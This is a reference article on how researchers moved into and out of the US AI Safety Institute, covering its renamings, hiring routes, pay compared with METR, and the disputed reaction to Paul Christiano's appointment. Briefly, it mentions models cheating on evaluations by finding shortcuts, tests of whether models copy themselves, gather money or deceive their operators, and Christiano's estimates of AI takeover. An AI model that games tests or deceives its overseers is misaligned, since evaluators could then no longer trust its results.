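# Movement of AI safety researchers into and out of the US AI Safety Institute

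## The government's AI testing office and the nonprofits it draws on

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the US Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It opened in November 2023 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "The institute" here means the office under any of these names. People have moved in both directions between the institute and the nonprofits and companies that worked out how to test advanced models.

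The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards. Its staff develop reliable ways to measure things, from physical units to the security of software, and write guidance for companies. Neither NIST nor the institute is a regulator, and companies mostly adopt the guidance because they find it useful.

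### Why the government set it up

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute during a visit to Britain for the first global AI Safety Summit. According to TIME, she promised that it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Britain announced its own institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a day later, and Japan followed in December. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said governments wanted to be able to check new models themselves because, until then, only the companies building them had tested them for safety.

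The institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on federal technology. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order from the beginning, became the institute's first director in February 2024 and said that the tasks the order gave NIST would come first. The other initial leader, Elham Tabassi, came from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and ran the technical programs. The best-known outside hire from the AI safety field was Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety that April.

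### What the institute does

Most of the work is model evaluation, which means testing an AI model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. To test whether a model can break into computers, for example, evaluators might build a practice network, hide a file on one of its machines, give the model the tools a human hacker would have, and tell it to fetch the file. If the model gets the file in 12 of 20 runs, its success rate on that task is 60%, which the evaluators can compare with the rate for last year's model or a human expert.

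AI models are hard to test. A model may score low only because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or too little time, or score high because it found a shortcut, such as looking up a published solution. The institute's research blog has an entry on this kind of cheating. Testers can't let a model try to make real biological or chemical weapons, so they often measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a related but harmless task with the model's help than without it. The method is still unsettled, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks the public to comment on draft guidance.

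NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's official tasks. The institute is to lead only unclassified evaluations and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards.

The institute needs a developer's consent to test a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it on safety evaluations during the Biden administration, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements too. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says their agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, and that the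 institute renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives. The institute doesn't need consent to test models with downloadable weights, since anyone can run them. It evaluated one such Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to NIST, and later assessed another, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The institute gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November 2026 carried by ABC News. The story also reports that the institute has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular models perform. The institute still publishes guidance on method, such as the uplift draft.

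### What it cannot do

The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. The Associated Press story compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then sets national standards. The institute can test a model if the developer cooperates, and may publish the results, but it cannot set national standards.

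The institute has also never had a law establishing it. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the institute into statute, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. At that point the institute existed at the executive branch's discretion, which is why a commerce secretary could rename it and rewrite its tasks by announcement.

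Biden's order did impose one real obligation, which required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of any safety tests they ran. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The relevant section explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also gives other agencies the leading roles. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. NIST's director is only consulted, and the order does not mention the institute. The White House finished the framework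 in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The office depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Developers grant it because they think the testing is competent, or politically wise, or both. Who works there therefore matters more than it would at an agency with subpoena power.

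### Two renamings

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first new name on 3 June 2025. According to MeriTalk, he justified the change by saying that national security had too long been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". This is an odd description of the institute, because its agreements and guidance had always been voluntary and the renaming lifted no legal limits. Lutnick's priorities were clear enough, though, and the announcement included a new list of tasks.

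MeriTalk published that list in full. Kelly's press statements and NIST's April 2024 profile of Christiano show the earlier remit most clearly.

| | Before June 2025 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall role | Lead US efforts on AI safety and trust | Serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Evaluations | Frontier models, especially abilities that bear on national security | Abilities that may threaten national security, especially cyber, biological and chemical |
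| Guidance | How to evaluate models and reduce their risks; watermarks to mark out AI-made content | How to measure and improve security; help with voluntary standards |
| Research | Fundamental research on AI safety | Collaborative research with industry |
| Foreign AI | Absent from Kelly's summary | Abilities and adoption of foreign systems; backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
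| Work abroad | Talks with allies on a level playing field for companies | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of standards |

The testing of American models for dangerous abilities survived almost unchanged. Christiano's profile already included the phrase "capabilities of national security concern" a year before Lutnick framed the institute's work entirely around national security. The new duties mostly concern rivals and markets: studying Chinese systems, tracking the competition, and arguing against other countries' rules. Kelly's summary of the mandate did not mention foreign AI, which proves little because it was only one sentence long, but later material also shows the change of direction. When the institute's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented its work in March 2026, none of the five focus areas in NIST (2026) contained the word "safety".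 They were adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

The institute's second renaming came from a government-wide change in terminology, not from anything to do with its work. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The official reason, given in the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, is that the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The week before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, points out that the new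 term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, at least until the president's science adviser drafts a new definition for Congress.

The institute was using its present name by 12 October, when the name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its current task list is the same as the June 2025 list, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and the list now refers only to "NIST staff", where it twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner.

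### ARC and METR

Two nonprofits appear repeatedly in the institute's staffing. Christiano founded the first, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Christiano is best known for his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. ARC's research is theoretical and aims to find methods that would still work on systems far more capable than today's.

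ARC began testing existing models as a side project. In 2022 it started a team, under the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, to find out whether current models could do dangerous things without human help, such as copying themselves to new computers and acquiring money. The team needed engineers, computing power and working relations with the AI companies, none of which a small theory group has much use for. In late 2023 the team separated from ARC and became Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) credits Christiano with launching a leading third-party evaluation initiative, now housed at METR. A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor the customer.

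### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the early money and many of the early recruits for this work came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford, and first focused on global poverty and the treatment of farm animals. The same reasoning then led some members to longtermism, the view that decisions now should give heavy weight to the welfare of people in the far future. If humanity survives, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so longtermists place great value on even a small reduction in the risk of extinction. They considered advanced AI one of the most serious and most neglected risks.

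Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, developed alongside the effective altruism movement. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has for years been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and its grantees have included the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

AI safety research and effective altruism overlap enough that an office hiring experienced evaluators will keep encountering candidates with ties to the movement, its donors or its organizations. Still, some AI safety researchers are not effective altruists, and some effective altruists are not longtermists. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade or two can worry about it purely for the sake of people already alive.

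### Why so few people could do the job

Sunak's remark that only the developers had tested new models was slightly too strong, because ARC's team had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in March 2023. Before 2023 most models were too weak to be worth testing for dangerous abilities, so almost nobody had learned how to do it. Universities did not teach it. People learned by spending months with a frontier model, preferably an unreleased one, which was possible only for employees of the company that had built it or of the few outside groups that the company gave access to.

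In the winter of 2023, the American and British governments both set out to hire evaluators from much the same few places: safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the new METR, and a few other nonprofits. The institute could also train people from neighboring fields such as cybersecurity, but that takes longer. Its budget made hiring harder, as did dismissals in 2025 and the quick turnover of directors in 2026.

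### Timeline

- **November 2023:** Harris announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- **February 2024:** Elizabeth Kelly becomes its first director.
- **April 2024:** NIST lists Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety.
- **3 June 2025:** Lutnick renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **April 2026:** Collin Burns becomes director and is out in under a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026).
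- **2 June 2026:** Trump orders a voluntary framework for access to frontier models.
- **25 June 2026:** The House science committee advances a bill to put the institute into law.
- **July 2026:** Director Chris Fall leaves after three months.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump orders agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
- **12 October 2026:** Reuters, using the name CAISSI, relays a report in The Information that three senior officials will move to the White House.
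- **24 November 2026:** NIST publishes the institute's draft guidance on measuring uplift.

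## Hiring AI safety researchers into the institute

The institute can hire a researcher as a federal employee, borrow one from another agency or a university, host one on a fellowship, or use one part time. Each route puts the salary on a different payroll, which matters because the government's maximum pay for an evaluator is below the minimum METR advertises for a research job.

### Federal appointments

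In an ordinary civil service hire, the agency posts a vacancy, personnel staff rate and rank the applicants, eligible veterans get preference, and a manager chooses from the top of the list. The government aims to finish in 80 days but often takes longer. The recruit gets a permanent job, paid from the agency's own budget. The process usually fails because good candidates give up waiting. Personnel staff who know little about machine learning may also rank an experienced evaluator below someone whose résumé repeats the wording of the notice.

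Direct-hire authority avoids much of this by letting an agency skip the ranking and the veterans' preference in occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. The institute has used it for technical posts, including one on its Frontier Assessment team, which measures what the strongest American and foreign models can do. For that post, NIST said it would send every applicant who met the minimum requirements to the hiring official. Applications for another research job, on evaluation methods, were open from 4 to 29 December 2025, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Background checks still take time after applications close. Because nobody ranks the applicants, the choice depends heavily on one manager's judgment, which leaves room for complaints of favoritism.

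The official job title for these researchers is "IT Specialist". Applicants need a year of relevant experience at a fairly senior level. Volunteer work can count as this experience, but a doctorate can't. NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé, which puts academics with long publication lists at a disadvantage. It also invites applicants to answer four unscored essay questions and has them certify that they wrote the answers without a language model. Recruits must be US citizens, pass a drug test, and file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

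The technical requirements are more sensible. For a research post on agent security, NIST asked for expertise in any one of three areas: building software that trains, runs or evaluates AI models; research on deep learning or on attacks against machine learning systems; or cybersecurity. Most METR engineers would probably qualify under the first. They also wouldn't have to move to Washington, since the institute has an office in downtown San Francisco.

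Job security is the weak point of these appointments. NIST can extend them for up to four years without a new competition, so they are not permanent. It may also impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless an official certifies in writing that keeping the recruit "advances the public interest". Under the older rules, an employee who completed probation without trouble stayed by default. Now a recruit can lose the job because the responsible official has left or has not completed the paperwork, and the institute has had no permanent director since July 2026. Recent hires were already the easiest to dismiss in the 2025 cuts.

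As of 30 September 2026, the institute was not hiring for any of its six teams, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

### Staff on loan

A detail is a temporary assignment of a federal employee to another agency. The lending agency usually keeps paying the salary, sometimes with reimbursement. Details are quick to arrange because the person has already passed the government's checks and the two agencies only need to agree on terms. They are also easy on the employee, who keeps the same pay and has a job to go back to.

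Conrad Stosz was director of AI at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and sets rules for their use of AI. He joined the institute on a temporary assignment in April 2024. On 15 August he announced on LinkedIn that the assignment had "officially become a full-time gig", with the title of head of policy, MeriTalk reported.

The lending agency can call a detailee back, though, and an employee who converts to a permanent post may have to serve a new probationary period. The larger limit is that only people who already work for the government can be detailed. This was not a problem for the head of policy job, since Stosz had spent two years at the budget office and nearly four before that in AI policy jobs at the Defense Department and in Congress. But almost nobody with long experience of testing frontier models was a federal employee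 in early 2024, so the institute could hardly have found such a person through a detail.

The institute can draw on a wider pool through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits for up to two years, extendable by two more. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays, and the researcher usually keeps the home employer's salary and benefits, even where these exceed the federal scale. How quickly a researcher can start depends mostly on how long the lawyers take. Companies can't lend staff under the Act. A nonprofit can, but only if an agency certifies it as eligible, and Congress wrote that part of the Act for organizations that offer governments and universities research or advice on public management. It is unclear whether an AI evaluator such as METR would qualify.

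The institute trains researchers on loan in its methods, then loses them when their loans end. These researchers also have a reason to please the employers they will return to, which raises the questions about outside ties that federal ethics rules try to address.

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, is the nearest documented example. He joined the institute in April 2024 as senior adviser, on public service leave from Stanford, to involve civil society groups in its work. A university program called Scholars in Service helped make the leave possible, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024). Neither Stanford nor the Commerce Department named the Act when announcing the appointment, so his case is good evidence that a university will support such a loan but doesn't establish which law the institute used.

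### Fellowships, guests and part-time service

Fellows work at an agency while another organization employs or pays them. The institute's Applied Systems team, which studies AI systems in everyday use, brings in researchers through the National Academies' NRC Research Associateship Program. The program has application cycles in February and August.

NIST as a whole also has the Professional Research Experience Program (PREP), which gives awards to universities or research consortia that then employ the researchers. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* helps develop tests and good practice for AI agents. SURA's *NIST PREP Research Associate in Performance of Machine Learning and AI Implementation* pays $84,480 and requires a master's degree and two years' experience. Neither post is at the institute, but the SURA salary gives an idea of the pay. It may suit someone early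 in a career, but it won't attract a senior evaluator.

A foundation can also pay a fellow's whole salary. The agency then gets the fellow's work for free, but critics can argue that the donor has bought influence inside it.

Guest researchers have a looser version of the same arrangement. *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a call NIST published in December 2025, offered guest arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as well as ordinary jobs. A guest normally keeps their employer and salary, so this is probably the easiest option for a METR employee who wants to work on one government project without resigning. The guest can work with the institute only as long as their employer allows it.

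Part-time researchers usually join as special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year and may keep an outside job. The agency can pay them by the day or not at all, and it can appoint them quickly because it doesn't need to run a competition. The ethics rules that come with the outside job are the main complication, but the 130-day limit is also a constraint. Spread evenly, it allows two and a half days a week, which is plenty for advice on method but awkward for testing a model before release, when a developer may grant access at short notice and the work fills every day until the deadline.

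### Where the first leaders came from

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* names the institute's first two leaders, appointed in February 2024. Potomac Officers Club's *Elizabeth Kelly, Elham Tabassi to Lead AI Safety Institute at NIST* gives their previous jobs. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* has short official biographies of the five leaders added in April.

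| Person | Post at the institute | Came from | Kind of employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House National Economic Council | Government |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Government |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | ARC | Nonprofit |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California | University |
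| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Commerce's Economic Development Administration | Government |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University, on leave | University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Government |

Four of the seven came from government, two from universities and one from a nonprofit. None came directly from a company. Counting Stosz, who arrived the same April but was in neither announcement, five of the eight came from government.

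Counting only the last employer leaves out a fair amount of the hires' earlier experience. Christiano had earlier worked at OpenAI. Russell was at a university in 2024, but he had spent over a decade managing research programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and its intelligence counterpart. The Commerce Department also described him in the present tense as director of his university's AI division, which is consistent with his being on loan from the university but doesn't establish it. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* gives the same previous employers for the April group, but it adds little because the reporter relied on the department's own statement.

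However they are counted, only one of the institute's seven leaders came from an AI safety organization, which doesn't look like a takeover by the AI safety movement. But Christiano's post had more bearing on the science, because his job was to design and conduct the tests of frontier models, while the leaders from government mostly handled administration, diplomacy and policy. This helps explain why NIST staff reportedly objected to his appointment in particular.

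### Which technical staff came from the safety nonprofits

The hiring of the institute's leaders is easy to document because the government announced it, but there is less on record about the staff below them. According to some websites, several of the institute's technical staff came from METR, ARC or Apollo Research, a British group best known for testing whether AI models deceive the people who run them. Such claims spread easily. Someone guesses at a staff member's career from a conference program and posts it on one site, another site copies the guess, and a reader who finds both mistakes them for independent confirmation.

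A move counts as documented only if at least one of these sources supports it:

- an official biography
- a page published by the old or the new employer
- the author list of a paper
- a statement by the person who moved

An official biography is usually the best source, since it tends to name the previous employer. Author lists give each author's affiliation at the time of writing, so a paper listing someone at METR and a later one listing them at the institute would show that the person moved, but not when. These lists need more care because some authors list two affiliations, or their old employer for work they finished after leaving. Personal statements such as Stosz's LinkedIn post are good evidence about the writer's own job, because colleagues would notice a false one. News stories that rely on unnamed officials may well be right, but if they are the only evidence for a move, it counts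 as reported rather than confirmed.

Christiano easily passes this test because NIST and the Commerce Department have both published biographies of him. A hasty reader could still take his part in METR's origins to mean that he was hired from METR, or count him twice, once for METR and once for ARC.

No official biography, employer's page, author list or personal statement has come to light showing that any member of the technical staff other than Christiano moved to the institute from METR, ARC or Apollo Research. This is only weak evidence that nobody else did, because the institute's careers page describes six teams without naming any members, and engineers in federal offices rarely get public biographies. So few places taught this kind of testing before 2024 that it would be surprising if Christiano were the only one. Still, the claim that "several" made the move should be treated as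 a rumor until someone names them.

A joint project doesn't prove that the institute hired any of the researchers involved. The institute's consortium had more than 200 members in 2024, including nonprofits, and an organization can belong to it without sending anyone to work for the government.

### What the institute can pay

The December 2025 research job paid between $120,579 and $195,200 a year. NIST's *Research EngineerScientist, Agent Security*, from a few months later and reposted by a commercial jobs site, gives a range of $121,785 to $197,200. Both maximums match the legal cap on most civil servants' pay. A manager therefore can't exceed them to win a candidate, and direct-hire authority speeds up the offer but doesn't raise the pay.

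METR pays much more. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, also from a repost, lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and METR was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers. The bottom of that range is $52,800 above the federal ceiling. Business Insider put METR's top advertised pay at $503,000 in August 2026, about two and a half times the ceiling, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the story.

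Company offers are harder to estimate, since much of the pay comes as shares. METR's careers page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", which gives a rough way to estimate the base salary in a company offer, though a recruiting page is not a neutral source.

A researcher with a company offer of $350,000, the midpoint of METR's range, would give up $152,800 a year by accepting the institute's maximum salary of $197,200. Over the four years that the appointment can last, the difference would be $611,200 before tax, not counting any shares. A federal pension narrows the gap a little. METR matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, which widens the gap again for someone choosing between METR and the institute.

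To compete on pay, the institute would need a bigger budget as well as a higher pay cap. The annual budget of $10 million that ABC News reported would cover the salaries of 50 people at the federal maximum, or 19 at METR's top salary, with almost nothing left in either case for computing, benefits or rent. The limited budget also makes staff loans and guest arrangements appealing, because another employer may pay some or all of the cost.

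Some people will take the pay cut. Reich called the job "an extraordinary honor and privilege" and said he had always wanted a chance to work in the federal government, though he also had a Stanford professorship to return to. The institute can offer evaluators a chance to be heard inside government and to work closely with national security agencies. Access to unreleased models used to be a stronger selling point, but METR works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Recruits who give up $150,000 a year for influence will also want to know who the director will be.

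### Does METR drain the pool?

METR struggles to hire despite its high pay. Beth Barnes, who runs it, told Business Insider that she would like the team to be many times larger and could raise the money, but that there are too few people to hire. METR had 35 staff at the time, according to 金融界. If an employer offering half a million dollars can't fill its posts, a government office offering less than $200,000 will probably struggle to hire even when it has vacancies.

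Competition for hires is likely to get worse. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a push for laws requiring outside audits of AI companies. Illinois passed one in July 2026. A stronger bill in Massachusetts would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a federal version in which the government would do some of the auditing until enough private auditors exist. The institute would be an obvious choice for that work, and would then need to hire the same scarce people sooner.

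Some people in the AI safety field think METR contributes to the shortage. They say about half of its staff had already been around the field for four to eight years, as doctoral students, research fellows, grantmakers or contractors, and would probably be doing related work if METR had not hired them. The reply from METR's side is that only two or three of its employees had full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining, and that it tries not to pull people away from other good work. It hired some of the others straight from university or partway through a doctorate.

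Much of this disagreement is about whom to count. METR's critics also count generalists and organizers, whom some of them consider scarcer than technical researchers, while its defenders counted only experienced technical staff. The narrower count is closer to what the institute needs, because its job notices ask for people who can build evaluations, do machine learning research or find security flaws. On that count, METR looks more like a training ground for the institute than a drain on its candidates, because it takes people with little evaluation experience who, after a year or two, have the experience NIST requires.

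Both sides accept that Anthropic has hired many more experienced safety researchers than METR has. If METR closed, the institute would gain at most 35 candidates. Some of them are not technical, some may not be citizens, and the institute would have to compete for them with companies that can pay several times as much.

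## The Christiano appointment and the reported objections of NIST staff

Official records confirm Paul Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety. He is the only hire from an AI safety nonprofit whose arrival reportedly led government scientists to threaten to quit. The report of those threats comes from one news story that cited anonymous sources, and other outlets then repeated it.

### Christiano and the post

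Christiano studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and finished a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley in 2017. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded ARC. In 2023 he joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. By early 2024 he had ties to two of the leading developers, the best-known outside evaluator and a foreign government's testing program. Anyone with comparable experience would probably have had similar ties.

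The U.S. Department of Commerce said that Christiano, as head of AI safety, would design and run tests of frontier models, write guidance on such testing, and advise on measures to make the models safer. The description did not include the power to block a model's release. Slashdot's headline, "Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute," is wrong, because he would not lead the institute.

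### The report of March 2024

On 7 March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. It cited "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation". One of them alleged that the department had rushed him through the hiring process "without anyone knowing until today". VentureBeat wrote that the choice "was said to come directly from" Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, but did not specify who said so. According to the story, employees were outraged because they feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism "could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity".

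VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment and had heard from none of them when it published.

VentureBeat's story was not neutral about effective altruism. The outlet had already run articles on a "widening web" of effective altruists in AI security. In this story, the reporter wrote that many people see the movement as "cult-like" and cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a famous adherent. The sources may still have been right, but someone with a grievance about effective altruism would have known to contact VentureBeat. The framing also probably gave Christiano's beliefs more prominence than the complaint about how the department hired him.

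### The announcement of 16 April

Forty days later Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety, along with four other new leaders whom she called "the best in their fields". NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said she was "very pleased to welcome" them and that they would help establish the measurement science for safe AI. NIST created a staff page for Christiano the next day.

Locascio's welcome is weak evidence of how her scientists felt, since she worked for Raimondo and would hardly have objected in a press release. The announcement also doesn't establish whether Raimondo chose Christiano personally. "Raimondo named Paul Christiano" may just be the usual wording, since the same sentence covers all five appointees, including an acting chief operating officer from elsewhere in the department.

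### How much of the report holds up

VentureBeat's sources knew about the appointment well before the public did, so at least one of them probably had access to somebody inside. This makes the report more credible, but it doesn't establish that anyone threatened to resign.

Effective altruists who discussed the story online soon asked whether the sources worked at NIST. A source with "direct knowledge of the situation" could be a NIST scientist, but could also be an official elsewhere in the Commerce Department or a friend of someone involved. One reader argued that the reporter would have said so if they were NIST employees. Another replied that a source might have asked her not to, for fear that managers would trace the leak. That seems reasonable, since few people are likely to have known about an unannounced hire.

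A bigger problem is that the March story didn't give even a rough count of the people threatening to leave. NIST had about 3,400 staff, as VentureBeat reported that February, and the story's wording would fit two angry scientists or fifty. The timing is also odd. If nobody knew about the hire until the day of the story, the threats were at most a few hours old, and people don't always act on what they say when they're upset.

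Ars Technica followed up after the announcement in an April article, reposted on NewsBlur, but found no public statement from any NIST employee considering leaving. The Commerce Department, which does not comment on staffing, gave it no useful information. The lack of public statements is some evidence against a large revolt, which would have been hard to keep quiet, but a few people could have left without telling the press why.

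No named employee, letter or resignation has since emerged to confirm the story, nor has an official denial. Later accounts add no new sources. Slashdot excerpted Ars Technica, which was summarizing VentureBeat, so all three rest on one report. By the standard this reference applies to staff moves, the threats are reported but unconfirmed. It would be surprising if nobody at NIST had objected, given how far the work departed from what the agency usually does, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that NIST staff revolted.

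Christiano stayed through the change of administration. He was still a senior technical adviser there in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and said he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. By then he was also running ARC again, as he had announced in *Returning to ARC*.

The objections deserve an answer whether or not NIST employees made them. VentureBeat's story combined several that need different answers.

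### Ties to effective altruism

Christiano does have ties to effective altruism. He once organized a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and send it all to a single charity, and raised nearly $50,000. He has also written about AI policy on an effective altruism forum, and the movement's largest AI safety funder has supported ARC.

An evaluator decides which dangers to look for, how hard to look and whom to hire. Someone whose colleagues and funders mostly rank human extinction among the worst risks will probably make those decisions differently from someone who worries about biased hiring software. A critic can therefore object to Christiano's appointment without thinking he would falsify a result. The institute's results also go out under NIST's name, which carries weight largely because NIST is seen as impartial. Critics of the movement made a similar point in VentureBeat, arguing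 that the focus on extinction takes attention away from bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, gave the main reply. He told VentureBeat that Biden, in his executive order, had specifically asked NIST and the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that work. On this view, the president had already chosen the priorities, and Christiano's philosophy had little influence on them.

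Calling Christiano "extremely qualified" needs a caveat, because his degrees are in mathematics and computer science, and nothing in his official biography suggests experience with weapons. He knew how to find out what a model can do, but he would have needed chemists and biologists to judge whether an answer would actually help someone build a weapon. Still, the government already employed many weapons experts and almost no one who had tested a frontier model.

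Ars Technica drew a different contrast, between NIST's scientific mission and the "more subjective and opinion-based" aims of effective altruists and longtermists. This contrast is weak because NIST's mission statement includes improving "our quality of life", which is also a value judgment. All agencies and their employees have aims, and a testing office should be judged by whether other people can check its tests.

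Kaushik's support for the appointment was conditional. He said he understood the apprehension among NIST's scientists and hoped Raimondo would "reconsider her choice" if an appointment drove out the agency's "superstar scientists". Some accounts quote only his praise or only his warning, but the two are consistent. He thought Christiano was right for the tasks, but that no single hire was worth losing the people who made NIST good at measurement. Which concern should take priority depends on how many people would have left, which nobody outside NIST knew.

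### The RAND letter

Six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, had raised a similar concern twelve weeks earlier, in a letter to Locascio on 14 December 2023 about the institute's plans to fund outside research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) summarizes the letter. The members wanted NIST to award the money transparently and hold recipients to ordinary scientific standards, and they asked for a briefing. They also wrote that findings in AI safety research "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from expert criticism.

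VentureBeat reported in February that the lawmakers were particularly concerned about a planned research partnership between NIST and the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism. The story also quoted Politico's report that the letter had "chastised" NIST for failing to announce a competitive process for its grants. The signers' press release mentions neither RAND nor effective altruism, so this account of their concern about the partnership relies on press reports.

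NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a Wired article reposted by AIPressRoom. On 19 December, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on how to evaluate AI models and probe them for weaknesses. Wired could not establish whether the letter had prompted this request.

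The letter is much better evidence than the March story because it was signed. Its signers were also not hostile to the institute, and one of them, Jay Obernolte, later wrote the bill that would establish the institute in law. The letter was about grants, though, not hiring. Many universities could have competed for research money, but far fewer people could have competed for Christiano's job, and a field that small will look self-referential however honest its members are. Still, both complaints were about NIST choosing from one small network without showing outsiders how it chose. After December, the Commerce Department had good reason to expect questions about how it made its next choice.

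### His estimates of catastrophe

Ars Technica introduced Christiano as someone known for predicting a 50 percent chance that AI development could end in "doom". His 2023 statement on the Bankless podcast was narrower. He put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at "something like" 10 to 20 percent, and gave "maybe" up to a "50-50 chance of doom" coming "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level". The higher estimate therefore assumes that human-level AI has been built, and it includes outcomes other than takeover.

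Listeners misread the figures, so Christiano clarified them in a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows the numbers as diagrams; this section uses a table. "Powerful AI" means AI that makes human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
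| Those systems don't take over, but build smarter ones that eventually do | 7% |
| AI takeover of either kind | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

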